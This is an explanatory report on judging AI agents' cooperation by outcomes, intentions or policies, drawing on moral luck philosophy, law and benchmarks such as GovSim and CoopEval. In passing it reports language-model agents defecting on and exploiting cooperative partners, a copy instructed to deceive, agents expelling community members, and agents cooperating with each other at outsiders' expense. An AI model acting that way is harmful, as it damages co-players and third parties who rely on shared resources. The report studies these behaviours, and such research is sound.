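# Whether AI cooperation should be judged by intentions, policies or realized outcomes

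## What can be judged when chance intervenes

An AI agent is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, and most current agents run on large language models. Researchers usually test whether such agents cooperate by having them play simple games with other agents. They then compute a cooperation score from an agent's moves, its payoffs or the results of its group. For example, *The Memory Curse* (2026), a study of language models in four repeated games, defines the cooperation rate as the share of choices in which a model picks the strictly cooperative option.

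Such a score is easy to interpret when agents get the outcomes they choose, but often they don't. A tool error or a hostile partner can lead a cooperative agent to a bad result or an exploitative agent to a good one. Whoever assesses the agent then has to decide whether to judge the result, the choice behind it, or the general rule that produced the choice. Ethics and criminal law have long dealt with this question, and psychologists and economists have studied it experimentally.

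### The two-dice game

*To Punish or to Leave* (Martin and Cushman, 2015) describes a game that isolates the problem. The Roller has $4 to share with the Responder but cannot divide it directly. Instead, the Roller chooses one of two six-sided dice and rolls it to decide the split. On the "fair" die, a roll of 1 to 4 gives each player $2, while a 5 or 6 gives the Roller all $4. The "selfish" die reverses the odds. Both players know these rules in advance.

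| Die chosen | Result | Chance, given that die | Roller gets | Responder gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Even split | 2 in 3 | $2 | $2 |
| Fair | Selfish split | 1 in 3 | $4 | $0 |
| Selfish | Selfish split | 2 in 3 | $4 | $0 |
| Selfish | Even split | 1 in 3 | $2 | $2 |

If two Rollers both throw a 6, the one who picked the fair die leaves the Responder with nothing, while the one who picked the selfish die hands over half. On average, though, the Roller earns about $2.67 with the fair die and about $3.33 with the selfish die, so a Roller who picks the fair die gives up about 67 cents to the Responder.

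Economists call this a trembling-hand game, meaning one in which chance can make the realized outcome differ from the intended action. *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009) used an earlier version with three dice and $10. The rules don't require a human Roller, so an AI agent could take that role without changing the odds.

### Four objects of judgment

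The realized outcome is the result after chance has had its effect, which here is whether the Responder takes home $2 or nothing. The intended action is the move the agent selected before chance could change it, which here is the choice of die.

Economists usually call the intended action the "intention". Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2013), in *It's the thought that counts*, ran repeated games in which every move had a one in eight chance of turning into its opposite. In their "explicit intentions" condition, players learned which move their partner had chosen and which move took effect, but not why the partner had chosen it.

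The motive behind a choice takes more work to find. A Roller might pick the fair die out of concern for the Responder or in the hope of a reward. In one condition, Martin and Cushman let Responders add up to $2 to the Roller's earnings or take up to $2 away, but applied these adjustments only one time in twelve, so that the Roller's choice would reflect real goodwill or its absence. Even if a Responder always gave the full $2 for the fair die and always took $2 for the selfish one, the Roller's expected earnings would shift by only 33 cents, half of what the fair die costs. A Roller who cared only about money would still take the selfish die, so anyone who understood the game and took the fair one had some other reason. Without an arrangement like this, choosing the fair die could reflect fear of retaliation as easily as kindness.

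A policy is the rule that gives an agent's probability of taking each action in every situation it might face. One Roller's policy might be to pick the fair die nine times in ten when the Responder can retaliate and one time in ten when she can't. A single round shows only one action in one situation, and very different policies could have produced it. Two agents with the same probabilities in every situation have the same policy, even if their motives differ.

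The meaning of "intention" is not settled in AI research. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) uses it for the strategy that a classifier recognises in an agent's sequence of moves, which is closer to a policy than to the choice of a die. This report uses it for both the intended action and the motive, and distinguishes them where the difference matters.

### The prisoner's dilemma, with and without errors

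Many cooperation tests for AI agents build on the prisoner's dilemma. The game is named after a story, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), in which a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each a deal. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor charge. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both prefer the outcome where both stay silent to the one where both confess.

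Game theorists call silence "cooperating" and confession "defecting", and they define the game by the order of its payoffs. The temptation to defect alone (T) is highest, followed by the reward for mutual cooperation (R), the punishment for mutual defection (P), and the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating alone (S). In one version that Rand and colleagues used, a player who cooperates loses 2 points and the other player gains 8. In each cell below, the row player's points come first.

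| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 6, 6 | −2, 8 |
| Defect | 8, −2 | 0, 0 |

When each move has a one in eight chance of flipping, two players who both mean to cooperate average 5.25 points a round instead of 6. Two players who both mean to defect average 0.75 instead of 0, because each occasionally cooperates by accident. A scorer who sees only executed moves will credit them for this accidental cooperation.

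Errors do more damage when the game repeats. Tit for tat, a well-known policy for the repeated game, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes an imperfect version that copies correctly 99% of the time. When two such players meet, one error starts a long run in which they take turns defecting. At any error rate above zero and below one half, their average payoff over a long enough game falls to that of two players who choose at random, (R + P + S + T)/4. With the payoffs in the table, that is 3 points a round, compared with 6 for players who make no errors.

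In such a run, players whose rule is to cooperate with anyone who cooperates intend most of their defections and carry them out correctly. A record of intended actions therefore leaves out the first, accidental defection but still includes the later ones it caused.

### Where chance enters a test

Luck can affect an AI agent's record before the agent acts, because testers choose the scenario, including the payoffs, the wording, the agent's role and how much of the past it can see. *The Memory Curse* varied the visible history from no rounds to 80 and reports that longer recall reduces cooperation. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* treats the language of the game and the agent's role as other factors that may change its strategy. The same agent may therefore look more cooperative in one scenario than in another.

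Chance can also determine an agent's co-players, the other agents in its game. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) reports an experiment in which copies of one language model, given different hidden instructions, played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A copy with neutral instructions earned 2.33 points a round against another neutral copy and 1.55 against one instructed to deceive. A score based on payoffs would therefore rate the same agent differently in the two pairings. Changing partners can matter as much as having bad ones. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cooperation models sustained by playing many rounds together deteriorated sharply once co-players varied.

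The model's own randomness also affects outcomes. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, a short piece of text, and draws one. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software tasks, for 60,000 attempts in all. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. The variation persisted even at temperature 0, which should in theory give the same answer every time, because rounding in the hardware and the way servers group requests still change the output. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and the small differences grew into different solutions. The size of the effect may be different in cooperation games, but the mechanism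 is the same.

Execution noise is a chance process that sometimes replaces an agent's intended action with another after the agent has chosen. Experimenters often add it on purpose. Tirapongprasert and colleagues code the intended action *a* as 0 or 1 and execute 1 − *a* instead with probability ε = 0.1. This flips about three of an agent's moves in a 30-round game, and the co-player cannot see which ones.

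*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) instead estimates an error rate by counting how often each model departs from the simple rule its play most resembles. The estimates run from about 7% of rounds for Grok 4.20 to 21% for GPT-5.4 Nano. Treating all of these departures as errors seems to overstate the error rate, because a model that perfectly followed a more complicated rule would also depart from the nearest simple one.

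Finally, the environment's responses vary. Tools fail or answer late, and outside services behave differently from one day to the next. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) also lists the scoring function as a source of randomness, so chance can affect the score even after the events being scored are over.

### Moral luck

Philosophers have a vocabulary for this problem, though they developed it for people. According to the Control Principle, we can assess agents morally only for what depends on factors under their control. A corollary is that two people should receive the same assessment if they differ only in ways that neither could control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) illustrates the principle's appeal with an example in which a woman steps on your toes and your anger fades once you learn that somebody pushed her.

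Ordinary practice often violates the principle. Cushman and colleagues give the example of two brothers, both poor shots, who set out after a man who has insulted their family. Jon shoots to kill but misses, while Matt aims over the man's shoulder, meaning only to scare him, and kills him. They write that in Massachusetts Jon could expect roughly five to ten years in prison and Matt a mandatory life sentence. If a judgment can be correct even though it depends this heavily on things outside the agent's control, then there is moral luck. Bernard Williams introduced the term, and Nagel's *Moral Luck* (1979) distinguishes four kinds.

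Resultant luck is luck in how an action turns out, as when a bird flies into the path of a bullet. Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations a person faces. Nagel's example is a concentration camp officer who might have led a harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power. Constitutive luck is luck in one's temperament and inclinations, such as a tendency to envy. Causal luck is luck in how earlier circumstances determine what one does, which raises the problem of free will. Some philosophers think causal luck is redundant because circumstantial and constitutive luck already cover it.

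Judging intentions instead of results removes only the first kind of luck on Nagel's list, luck in how things turn out. Circumstances and character are also subject to luck, and they shape intentions. Nagel argues that if we subtract everything an agent does not control, the area left to judge shrinks to "an extensionless point".

*Stoic Ethics for Artificial Agents* (2017) brought moral luck and control into the discussion of AI as part of a case for judging artificial agents by their virtues. The pairing below of Nagel's four kinds of moral luck with the sources of chance in a test is this report's interpretation, not an established result. It classifies where luck enters and does not require an AI agent to be morally responsible for anything.

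| Kind of luck | Counterpart in an AI test | What it affects first |
|---|---|---|
| Resultant | Execution noise, the environment | Realized outcome |
| Circumstantial | Scenarios, co-players | Intended action |
| Constitutive | Training, and any persona the tester assigns | Policy |
| Causal | The model's random sampling | Intended action |

The fit is imperfect in places. Co-players belong partly in the first row, because a co-player's simultaneous move changes the payoffs after the agent has chosen. The last row is the most debatable. If an agent's policy is to pick the fair die 80% of the time, one can call a selfish pick bad luck or say that the agent is the kind that picks the selfish die one time in five. Someone who judges policies will prefer the second description.

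### What the judgment is for

People judge agents for several reasons, and not all of them require the same evidence. One reason is to decide whether an agent deserves praise or blame. For Nagel, blaming someone goes beyond saying it is bad that something happened or that the person exists. Whether AI agents can deserve anything in this sense remains open, but people blame them anyway. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) found that participants generally blamed artificial agents about as much as they blamed humans or corporations. The one odd exception was that an artificial agent that caused harm received less blame than one that got lucky and caused none.

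A second reason is to change what the agent does next. Biologists and psychologists call it partner control when one party rewards or punishes another for this purpose, and a developer who trains an agent with a reward signal does something similar. But in the two-dice game, as Martin and Cushman point out, a Roller who picks the fair die and rolls a 6 has already taken the most generous option available, so punishment can't teach the Roller to choose better and might even make the Roller less generous.

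Partner choice, the decision whether to stay with a partner or leave, calls for predicting what the partner will do. A Responder deciding whether to play another round with the same Roller wants to know which die the Roller will pick next, and the last die picked is better evidence of that than the last number rolled.

A developer deciding whether to deploy an AI agent also has to predict how it will act, but on behalf of many other people. Bjarnason and colleagues note that test scores guide deployment decisions that can affect millions of users. Those users will bring scenarios and co-players that no test included, so the prediction has to extend well beyond the recorded rounds. The developer also has to consider bad outcomes caused by chance. Even if an agent picks the fair die every time, one Responder in three still gets nothing, and the way to fix that is to change the dice.

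## The case for judging by realized outcomes

Judging the two-dice game by realized outcomes means thinking worse of a Roller who throws a 6 with the fair die than of one who throws a 6 with the selfish die. That verdict violates the Control Principle, and hardly anyone defends it without qualification. Some philosophers hold the more moderate view that results matter in addition to the choice behind them, and much of the law reflects this view. People who test AI agents often score results alone, mostly for practical reasons.

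### Answering for what one causes

Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Everyone who hears of the accident will be sorry, but the driver will feel something more, which Williams called agent-regret. He will think how much better it would have been had he acted differently, and he may want to make amends to the family. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Williams as writing that there is "something special about his relation to this happening", which remains even though he was not at fault. A driver who said only that he had kept to the speed limit would seem to have missed something.

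But agent-regret falls short of blame, and Williams offers only uncertain support for blaming people by results. In a 1993 postscript he granted that morality, as usually conceived, has no room for luck. He concluded that we should care about a broader kind of value, which he called ethical, that does depend on luck. His example was an artist who leaves his family to pursue his art, a decision that only success might justify.

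In *Moral Luck and the Unfairness of Morality*, Hartman defends the stronger idea that results can change how much blame a person deserves. In his example, two people drive home drunk from a party, swerve and hit the kerb. The first driver, whom he calls Killer, kills a pedestrian standing there. The second, Merely Reckless, harms no one because nobody is standing at that kerb. The usual objection is that blaming Killer more would be unfair, since only luck separates the two.

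Hartman replies that most philosophers who raise this objection already accept that luck can affect blame in other cases. A third character, Works Tonight, would have driven drunk from the same party if her employer hadn't called her in. Most people blame her less than Merely Reckless, although only luck separates these two as well. Hartman suggests two conditions that make this difference fair. The event must depend at least partly on something the agent freely did or failed to do, and the agent must have had a fair opportunity to avoid it. Merely Reckless meets both conditions for driving drunk, and Works Tonight meets neither. But Killer also meets both for the pedestrian's death, which depended on her decision to drive and could have been foreseen and avoided. Hartman adds that luck in results is in one respect fairer than other kinds, such as luck in upbringing, because people can refuse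 the risk of killing a pedestrian by staying sober or leaving the car at home.

This reply works against people who accept luck in circumstances but reject luck in results as unfair. It doesn't answer those who reject both, and it shows only that extra blame for Killer would be no more unfair than other blame we accept. Michael Zimmerman holds that Killer is responsible for more things than Merely Reckless, since she is responsible for a death, but is no more blameworthy.

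The reply also fails to cover some unlucky agents. A Roller who picks the fair die has no safer die to pick, so unlike Killer, she never had the chance to refuse the risk. The same is true of an AI agent that chooses to cooperate but defects because of execution noise. Hartman's conditions therefore allow more blame when a bad risk ends badly, but no blame for an agent that chose as well as it could.

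The two sides agree more readily about what an agent owes after causing harm. Hartman points out that, even if both drivers are equally to blame, Killer owes the pedestrian's family an apology and some attempt at repair, while Merely Reckless owes them nothing. On any view, then, what an agent owes depends partly on what happened.

### Punishment as a lottery

The philosopher David Lewis offered another defense of attaching consequences to results, one that doesn't assume results affect guilt. In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (Lewis, 1989), Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy with equal malice and effort. Dee hits and gets the death penalty, while Dum misses and gets a short prison sentence. Lewis could find no good reason for the difference. One possible reason is that success is evidence of a wholehearted attempt, which deserves a harsher sentence. Lewis answers that it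 is poor evidence, and that we wouldn't sentence people by their age even if old age predicted wholeheartedness better than success does.

He then imagines a court that sentences every attempted murderer to a lottery, with odds that match the risk the victim faced. Someone who exposed a victim to an 80% chance of death draws from eight short straws and two long ones, and a short straw means execution. Lewis alters this arrangement one step at a time:

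1. An official draws the straws before the trial and keeps the result secret.
2. The official announces the result at once.
3. Winners serve a short prison term instead of going free.
4. A re-enactment of the crime, with a stand-in victim, replaces the straws.
5. The original crime serves as its own re-enactment, so the criminal loses the lottery if the victim died.

The last arrangement is the current practice of punishing murder more than attempted murder. Lewis argues that none of the steps changes how just the arrangement is, so the current practice is exactly as just as the open lottery.

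Whether the open lottery is just depends on what equal treatment means. Its defender can say that everyone who imposed the same risk faces the same odds, and that we already accept lotteries as a fair way to hand out burdens we can't divide. Its critic can say that some of these equally guilty people die while others live. Lewis thinks the defender has the better argument, but when he asks whether the practice is just, he concludes, "Most likely it isn't, but I don't understand why not."

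Even if the argument succeeds, it only partly supports judging by outcomes. Lewis insists that success is irrelevant to guilt and desert, so an assessor could follow him in tying penalties to results and still rate Dee and Dum as equally bad agents.

The lottery can also deter selfish choices, as the two-dice game shows. Suppose the Roller paid a fixed fine every time the Responder got nothing. A Roller would pay it one time in three with the fair die and two times in three with the selfish die. Since the selfish die earns about 67 cents more on average, any fine above $2 would make the fair die more profitable. Whoever collects the fine doesn't need to know which die the Roller picked. However, a third of Rollers who chose the fair die would be fined for bad luck, although over many rounds all fair-die Rollers would pay about the same.

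### What the law does

American law punishes murder more severely than attempted murder, and results also matter in tort law, which deals with compensation for private wrongs. There, liability for negligence depends on harm. If two drivers forget to have their brakes checked and the brakes fail, the one who hits a child is liable for the injury, while the one who rolls to a stop on an empty road usually owes nothing.

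The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked in 1968 why a criminal should receive a lighter punishment merely because the harm he intended happened not to occur, when he may be just as dangerous and just as wicked. For at least some offences, the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, prescribes the same punishment for an attempt as for the completed crime. Some legal theorists favour this approach.

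Defenders of the usual practice often don't claim that successful offenders are worse people. Henning Jensen, for example, argued that everybody takes some risks, and that blaming people for every one would demand more care than anyone could manage. Requiring punishment or compensation only from those who cause harm is less demanding, he argued, and it helps restore the integrity of the person who caused it. This argument fits careless drivers better than it fits Dum, whose risk was not an ordinary one.

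AI gives the law another reason not to rely on intentions. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from the premise that current AI agents don't have intentions in the way humans do. If liability required an intention, people could escape it by having an AI do the work. They propose two remedies already familiar in law. Courts can presume that the AI intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or they can apply an objective standard, such as reasonable care, regardless of what happened inside the AI. In either case, the people and companies behind the AI are responsible.

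Ayres and Balkin base their argument for objective standards on the reason the law considers states of mind. American public figures who sue for defamation have to show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This protects speakers who would otherwise keep quiet for fear of making an honest mistake. A language model has no such fear and no liberty to protect. So if a model invents crimes and attributes them to a real person, they would have the court ask whether its designers took reasonable care in choosing training data, filtering harmful output and testing the system.

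This proposal removes the need to establish an AI's intentions, but it doesn't judge by results, because reasonable care depends on how someone behaved and what risks they took. A designer who took every sensible precaution could escape liability for a rare false statement, however much damage it did. Only strict liability, which requires no fault, comes close to judging by results, and Ayres and Balkin would apply it to AI only where the law already applies it to people.

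Their premise is also open to dispute. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) cites experimental evidence that autonomous AI agents persist in goals and form strategies of their own. As an alternative to making AI systems legal persons, it proposes factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose.

### Scoring what happened

Outcomes appeal to people who test AI agents mainly because testers can record them. They can log how many fish an agent caught or how many points it earned, but they have to infer its reasons. Other people also have a stake in outcomes, since a village that lives off a lake needs fish in it whatever its fishermen intended.

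GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*, shows how such scoring works. Five agents, all running on the same language model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private and then discuss them. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if the stock falls below 5 tons the lake collapses permanently. The group can therefore take 50 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely, or 10 tons each. Two other scenarios, a shared pasture and a polluted river, use the same mathematics.

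The scores come entirely from catches and stocks. Survival time is the number of months the resource lasts, and the survival rate is the share of runs that last all twelve months. Efficiency compares the total catch with the 600 tons a group could sustainably catch in a year, so a group that empties the lake in the first month catches 100 tons and scores 16.7%. Equality measures how evenly the agents shared the catch, and over-usage is the share of harvests above the sustainable level. *Reproducibility Study of “Cooperate or Collapse”* (2025) states the criterion behind these scores, which is that agents have cooperated if they keep extracting the resource without depleting it.

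A group can fail by this criterion without being greedy. GPT-4o, the best model of 2024, preserved the resource in 8 of 15 runs, and most of the other models did far worse. Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of their catches. Survival improved when a prompt asked agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. The outcome is the same whether greed or miscalculation depletes the fish, but a developer would want to know which one to correct.

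A group can also succeed in very different ways. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) extended GovSim so that agents could write laws as short programs and vote on them. In the harshest version, the lake eventually supports only four of the five agents. The main score is the share of runs in which the community lasts twelve rounds and nobody starves. It was 2.5% in the basic set-up and rose to 27.5% (11 of 40 runs) when the agents could reason at greater length. It rose by the same amount when they instead started with a treasury of 100 units. The community had removed members in all eleven successes with longer reasoning, but all five members were still there at the end in ten of the eleven successes with a treasury.

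A defender of outcome scoring can respond well to this example by recording more outcomes. The main score was misleading on its own, but whether a community expelled anyone is also an outcome, and Rehm recorded it separately. Piatti and colleagues also report several measures because they think no single one can capture the state of such a game. But extra measures won't always help. Two groups that empty the lake on the same schedule, one through greed and one through bad arithmetic, leave identical records of catches and stocks.

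### Cooperation out of self-interest

CoopEval, the benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, tests which arrangements lead selfish agents to cooperate. It puts six language models, the newest from late 2025, through the prisoner's dilemma and three other games. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to contribute to a pot that benefits everyone. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price and gain by undercutting the other. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. Every model is instructed to maximise its own points. The models play every possible match-up, making more than 50,000 decisions in all.

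The models play each game once unchanged, and then with one of four mechanisms added. Under repetition, the same players meet for many rounds. Under reputation, partners change but each player sees the other's record. Under mediation, players can hand their move to a mediator whose plan is public. For example, the mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Under contracts, players agree to transfer points depending on their moves. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. If a contract makes a lone defector transfer 2 points to the cooperator, then cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does. The models write the mediators' plans and the contracts themselves and vote on which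 to use.

The scores are payoffs, rescaled so that 0 is what players get when everyone defects and 1 is what they get when everyone cooperates. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which models that earn more become more common.

| Mechanism | Average score, all models equally common | Average score after selection for high earners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
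| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not applicable |
| Reputation, with records of past partners | 0.23 | Not applicable |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, five of the six models defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. With mechanisms, cooperation became common, and the models explained it mostly by self-interest. Another model checked their written reasoning for fifteen kinds of justification, and the most common were maximising one's own payoff and finding the best strategy given what others would do.

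These payoffs measure cooperation reasonably well for a whole group, but badly for a single agent. In the games without a mechanism, GPT-4o scored lowest of the six models, at −0.13, because the others exploited its cooperation. The five defectors scored between about 0.09 and 0.14. Tewolde and colleagues present the individual figures as a measure of performance, and using them to measure cooperativeness would rank the models nearly backwards. GPT-4o's moves weren't clear evidence of kindness, though, because in some cases it worked out which action had the highest payoff and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

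If contracts produce 80% of the possible gains from cooperation among self-interested agents, the agents' motives may not matter. Tewolde and colleagues consider it a strength that their approach is morally neutral. Training an agent to be kind works only if its developer or user chooses to do it, and selection drove out the more cooperative agents in games without a mechanism but increased cooperation in games with one. Someone who designs a marketplace for AI agents and can enforce its contracts has little need to know why the agents keep them.

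The agents' motives matter more once they leave that marketplace. The same models cooperated under contracts and defected without them, so a high score under contracts reflects both the model and the contract. A contract also protects only the parties to it, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents can cooperate with each other at everyone else's expense. CoopEval also doesn't establish which motives the models would have in a game by default, because the instruction to maximise their own points partly determined the reasoning they gave.

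### When results are the better guide

Tomasik (2013), in *Should We Base Moral Judgments on Intentions or Outcomes?*, treats the choice as a problem about learning. He defines good intentions as aiming at the best expected result given what one knows, so a kind but careless person doesn't have them.

Tomasik's example in favour of judging by results is Mariko, whose family fishes for a living. She kills each fish by destroying its brain, to spare it from slowly suffocating. One time in a hundred she misses, and the fish may suffer more than if she had left it alone. Tomasik assigns a value of 0 to letting a fish suffocate, +1 to a clean kill and −1 to a miss. If Mariko receives praise or blame for each result, her average reward for trying settles near 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. That is better than 0, so she keeps trying, and nobody has to examine her intentions. The method requires many repetitions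 and rewards that match the real stakes. It suits small, frequent actions whose failures are bearable. It also leaves less room for self-deception than judging by expected value, where people can adjust their beliefs until the option they prefer comes out best.

Expected value is a better guide than realized outcomes when the odds are already well known. Tomasik imagines tossing a fair coin, where heads sends one more chicken to a factory farm and tails spares two. Each toss spares half a chicken on average, so a run of heads is no reason to stop unless the tosser has grounds to doubt that the coin is fair. Judging by results can also discourage people who chose well but were unlucky, which is one reason most employers assess effort as well as results.

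Expected value is also the only workable guide when there will be few trials and a failure could be disastrous. Tomasik cites the Cuban Missile Crisis, which ended without a nuclear war but could easily have led to one. The good outcome doesn't make the leaders who ran that risk blameless, and nobody could repeat the crisis to find out how often it would end well. A tester can run a simulated fishery thousands of times, and the average result is good evidence of how a group of AI agents manages that particular lake. But an agent in charge of a real fishery may not get a second try if it destroys the fishery, and a good first year is weak evidence that the agent was careful.

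## The case for judging by intentions

Imagine two Rollers who both pick the fair die because they want the Responder to have a good chance of getting half. One throws a 2, and the Responder takes home $2. The other throws a 6, and the Responder gets nothing. People who favour judging by intentions think the second Roller deserves exactly as much credit as the first. Their argument runs as follows:

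1. By the Control Principle, two agents who differ only in factors beyond their control deserve the same assessment.
2. The two Rollers made the same choice for the same reason and differ only in the number they threw.
3. Neither of them controlled that number.
4. They therefore deserve the same assessment.

The same reasoning covers two AI agents that both choose to cooperate when execution noise flips the move of only one.

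The argument rules out the roll as a basis for praise or blame, but it doesn't show that the choice is a better basis. That requires a further premise, that agents control their intentions in a way they don't control results. Nagel's argument that luck also affects intentions casts doubt on this premise. The argument against judging by the roll also doesn't rule out other kinds of judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we judge states of affairs as well as people. It is bad that a Responder goes home with nothing, even if nobody is to blame.

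### From Kant to Khoury

In the best-known statement of the idea, Immanuel Kant wrote in 1785 that a good will would still shine by itself "like a jewel" even if bad luck kept it from achieving anything. For Kant, having a good will meant using every means within one's control, not just wishing. A Roller who picks the selfish die while hoping for an even split therefore doesn't have a good will. Adam Smith had argued in 1759 that all deserved praise or blame must ultimately belong to the "intention or affection of the heart", though he also noticed that people's judgments depend on results.

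Khoury (2011), in *Moral Responsibility and Quality of Will*, defends a modern version. He argues that an agent's responsibility depends entirely on the agent's mental states at the time of acting, so two agents in the same state of mind can't differ in responsibility. In later work he concludes that we are responsible only for our willings, roughly our efforts of will. If a reckless driver is responsible for a pedestrian's death, then an equally reckless driver who met no pedestrian is responsible for less, purely because of luck. Khoury avoids this result by denying that either driver is responsible for a death.

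Other philosophers think this goes too far. *Moral Responsibility in a Vat* argues that even if luck in results makes no difference to moral responsibility, it doesn't follow that only inner willings count. *Blameworthiness, willings, and practical decisions* argues that Khoury's position is inconsistent and that people can be blameworthy for a decision, the mental act of forming an intention. This dispute matters little in the two-dice game, because willings and decisions both come before the roll.

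Khoury must also answer Hartman's objection that luck in results is no more unfair than other luck we let affect blame, such as the luck in upbringing that shapes what people will. In a later handbook chapter, *Moral Luck*, he argues that luck needn't mean lack of control, and that it might instead be defined as whatever lies outside a person's willings. On that definition, a roll of the die is luck but a generous or selfish will isn't, whatever shaped it. This makes his position consistent, but it will persuade only people who already think willings are what matter.

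### Responsible for more, or more blameworthy

Zimmerman holds that, of Hartman's two drunk drivers, Killer is responsible for more than Merely Reckless but is no more blameworthy. He distinguishes the scope of responsibility, which is the list of things an agent is responsible for, from its degree, which is how blameworthy or praiseworthy the agent is. In his view, the drivers are equal in degree because Merely Reckless would also have killed a pedestrian if one had been standing at that kerb. Khoury quotes him as writing that "degree of responsibility counts for everything, scope for nothing". *Resultant moral luck and the scope of moral responsibility* (Rolffs, 2023) describes Khoury's view as more resolute than Zimmerman's, since it protects both scope and degree from luck.

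A tester could use Zimmerman's distinction by keeping two records, one of what an agent brought about and one of how well it chose. If a Roller threw a 6 with the fair die and the Responder got nothing, that result would go in the Roller's first record but wouldn't lower the rating in the second. A cooperation score computed from payoffs merges the two.

Zimmerman extends his reasoning to people who never got the chance to do wrong. George shoots Henry for insulting him. Georg doesn't shoot Henrik, but only because Georg is deaf and never heard Henrik's insults. If Georg would freely have fired had he heard them, Zimmerman considers him as blameworthy as George, even though he isn't responsible for anything. Khoury replies that this makes nearly everyone both maximally blameworthy and maximally praiseworthy, because for almost any act there are circumstances in which we would have freely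 done it. Critics also doubt that there is always a fact about what a person would freely have done. This doubt is weaker for software, because a tester can run a copy of an agent in the situation the original never faced.

### Outcomes as evidence of intentions

If results don't affect what people deserve, we need another explanation for why we blame murderers more than people who try to kill and fail. One answer, which philosophers call the epistemic argument, is that we are judging intentions in both cases. We rarely know exactly what a person intended or how committed they were, so we treat success as some evidence of a serious plan.

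The two-dice game shows how well a result can indicate the Roller's choice. Suppose the Responder can't see which die the Roller picked and at first thinks each is equally likely. A selfish split then raises the probability that the Roller picked the selfish die from 1/2 to 2/3. The Responder can reasonably think somewhat worse of the Roller, although the suspicion will be wrong one time in three. If the Responder can see the die, the roll adds no information about the choice, so the epistemic argument gives no reason to judge the Roller by it.

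Experiments by Kneer and Machery, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, support a version of this argument. Participants who compared two agents who differed only in the outcomes of their actions tended to blame them equally. Participants who read about only one of the agents assigned more blame when the harm was worse. Nearly all of that difference came from their belief that the agent who caused more harm had been more negligent. This explains some outcome-based judgments but doesn't justify them, because the agent who caused more harm was no more careless than the other.

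Results have limits even as evidence. The epistemic argument can explain away luck in results and perhaps luck in circumstances, where what people do is often our best evidence of what they would have done. It is hard to see how it could explain away luck in character.

### Calculating blameworthiness

Judging an AI agent by its intentions requires a definition of intention that can apply to software. Some older AI systems had their intentions written explicitly in their code. Modern agents learn from data and have no component labeled as an intention, so several researchers have tried to define intention by how an agent's choices relate to their likely effects.

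Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, begin with blameworthiness. They compare the action an agent took, *a*, with an alternative, *a′*, and ask how much more likely *a* made some bad outcome. They call this difference δ and set it to zero if *a* made the outcome less likely. They then reduce the blame if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

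blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost of *a′*) / N

N is a number larger than the cost of any available action. The larger the assessor makes it, the less cost counts as an excuse. If there are several alternatives, the agent's blameworthiness is the highest value calculated for any of them.

In the two-dice game, suppose the bad outcome is that the Responder gets nothing. Its probability is 2/3 with the selfish die and 1/3 with the fair one, so δ for choosing the selfish die is 1/3. The fair die costs the Roller about 67 cents in expected earnings. The number rolled doesn't affect blameworthiness. If N is $4, the selfish Roller's blameworthiness is 1/3 × (4 − 0.67)/4, or about 0.28. If N is $1, it falls to about 0.11. A Roller who picks the fair die has zero blameworthiness, because the selfish die would have made the bad outcome more likely.

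For this calculation the assessor needs to know which actions were available, how burdensome each would have been for the agent and how likely each was to lead to the outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities the agent should have had when, for example, a drunk driver sincerely believes that an accident is unlikely, or a doctor doesn't know about a drug's dangers because he never read the warnings. The choice of probabilities matters for language models that overfish a simulated lake because they misjudge how quickly the fish recover. They are blameworthy by a competent fisherman's estimates, even though they may be blameless by their own.

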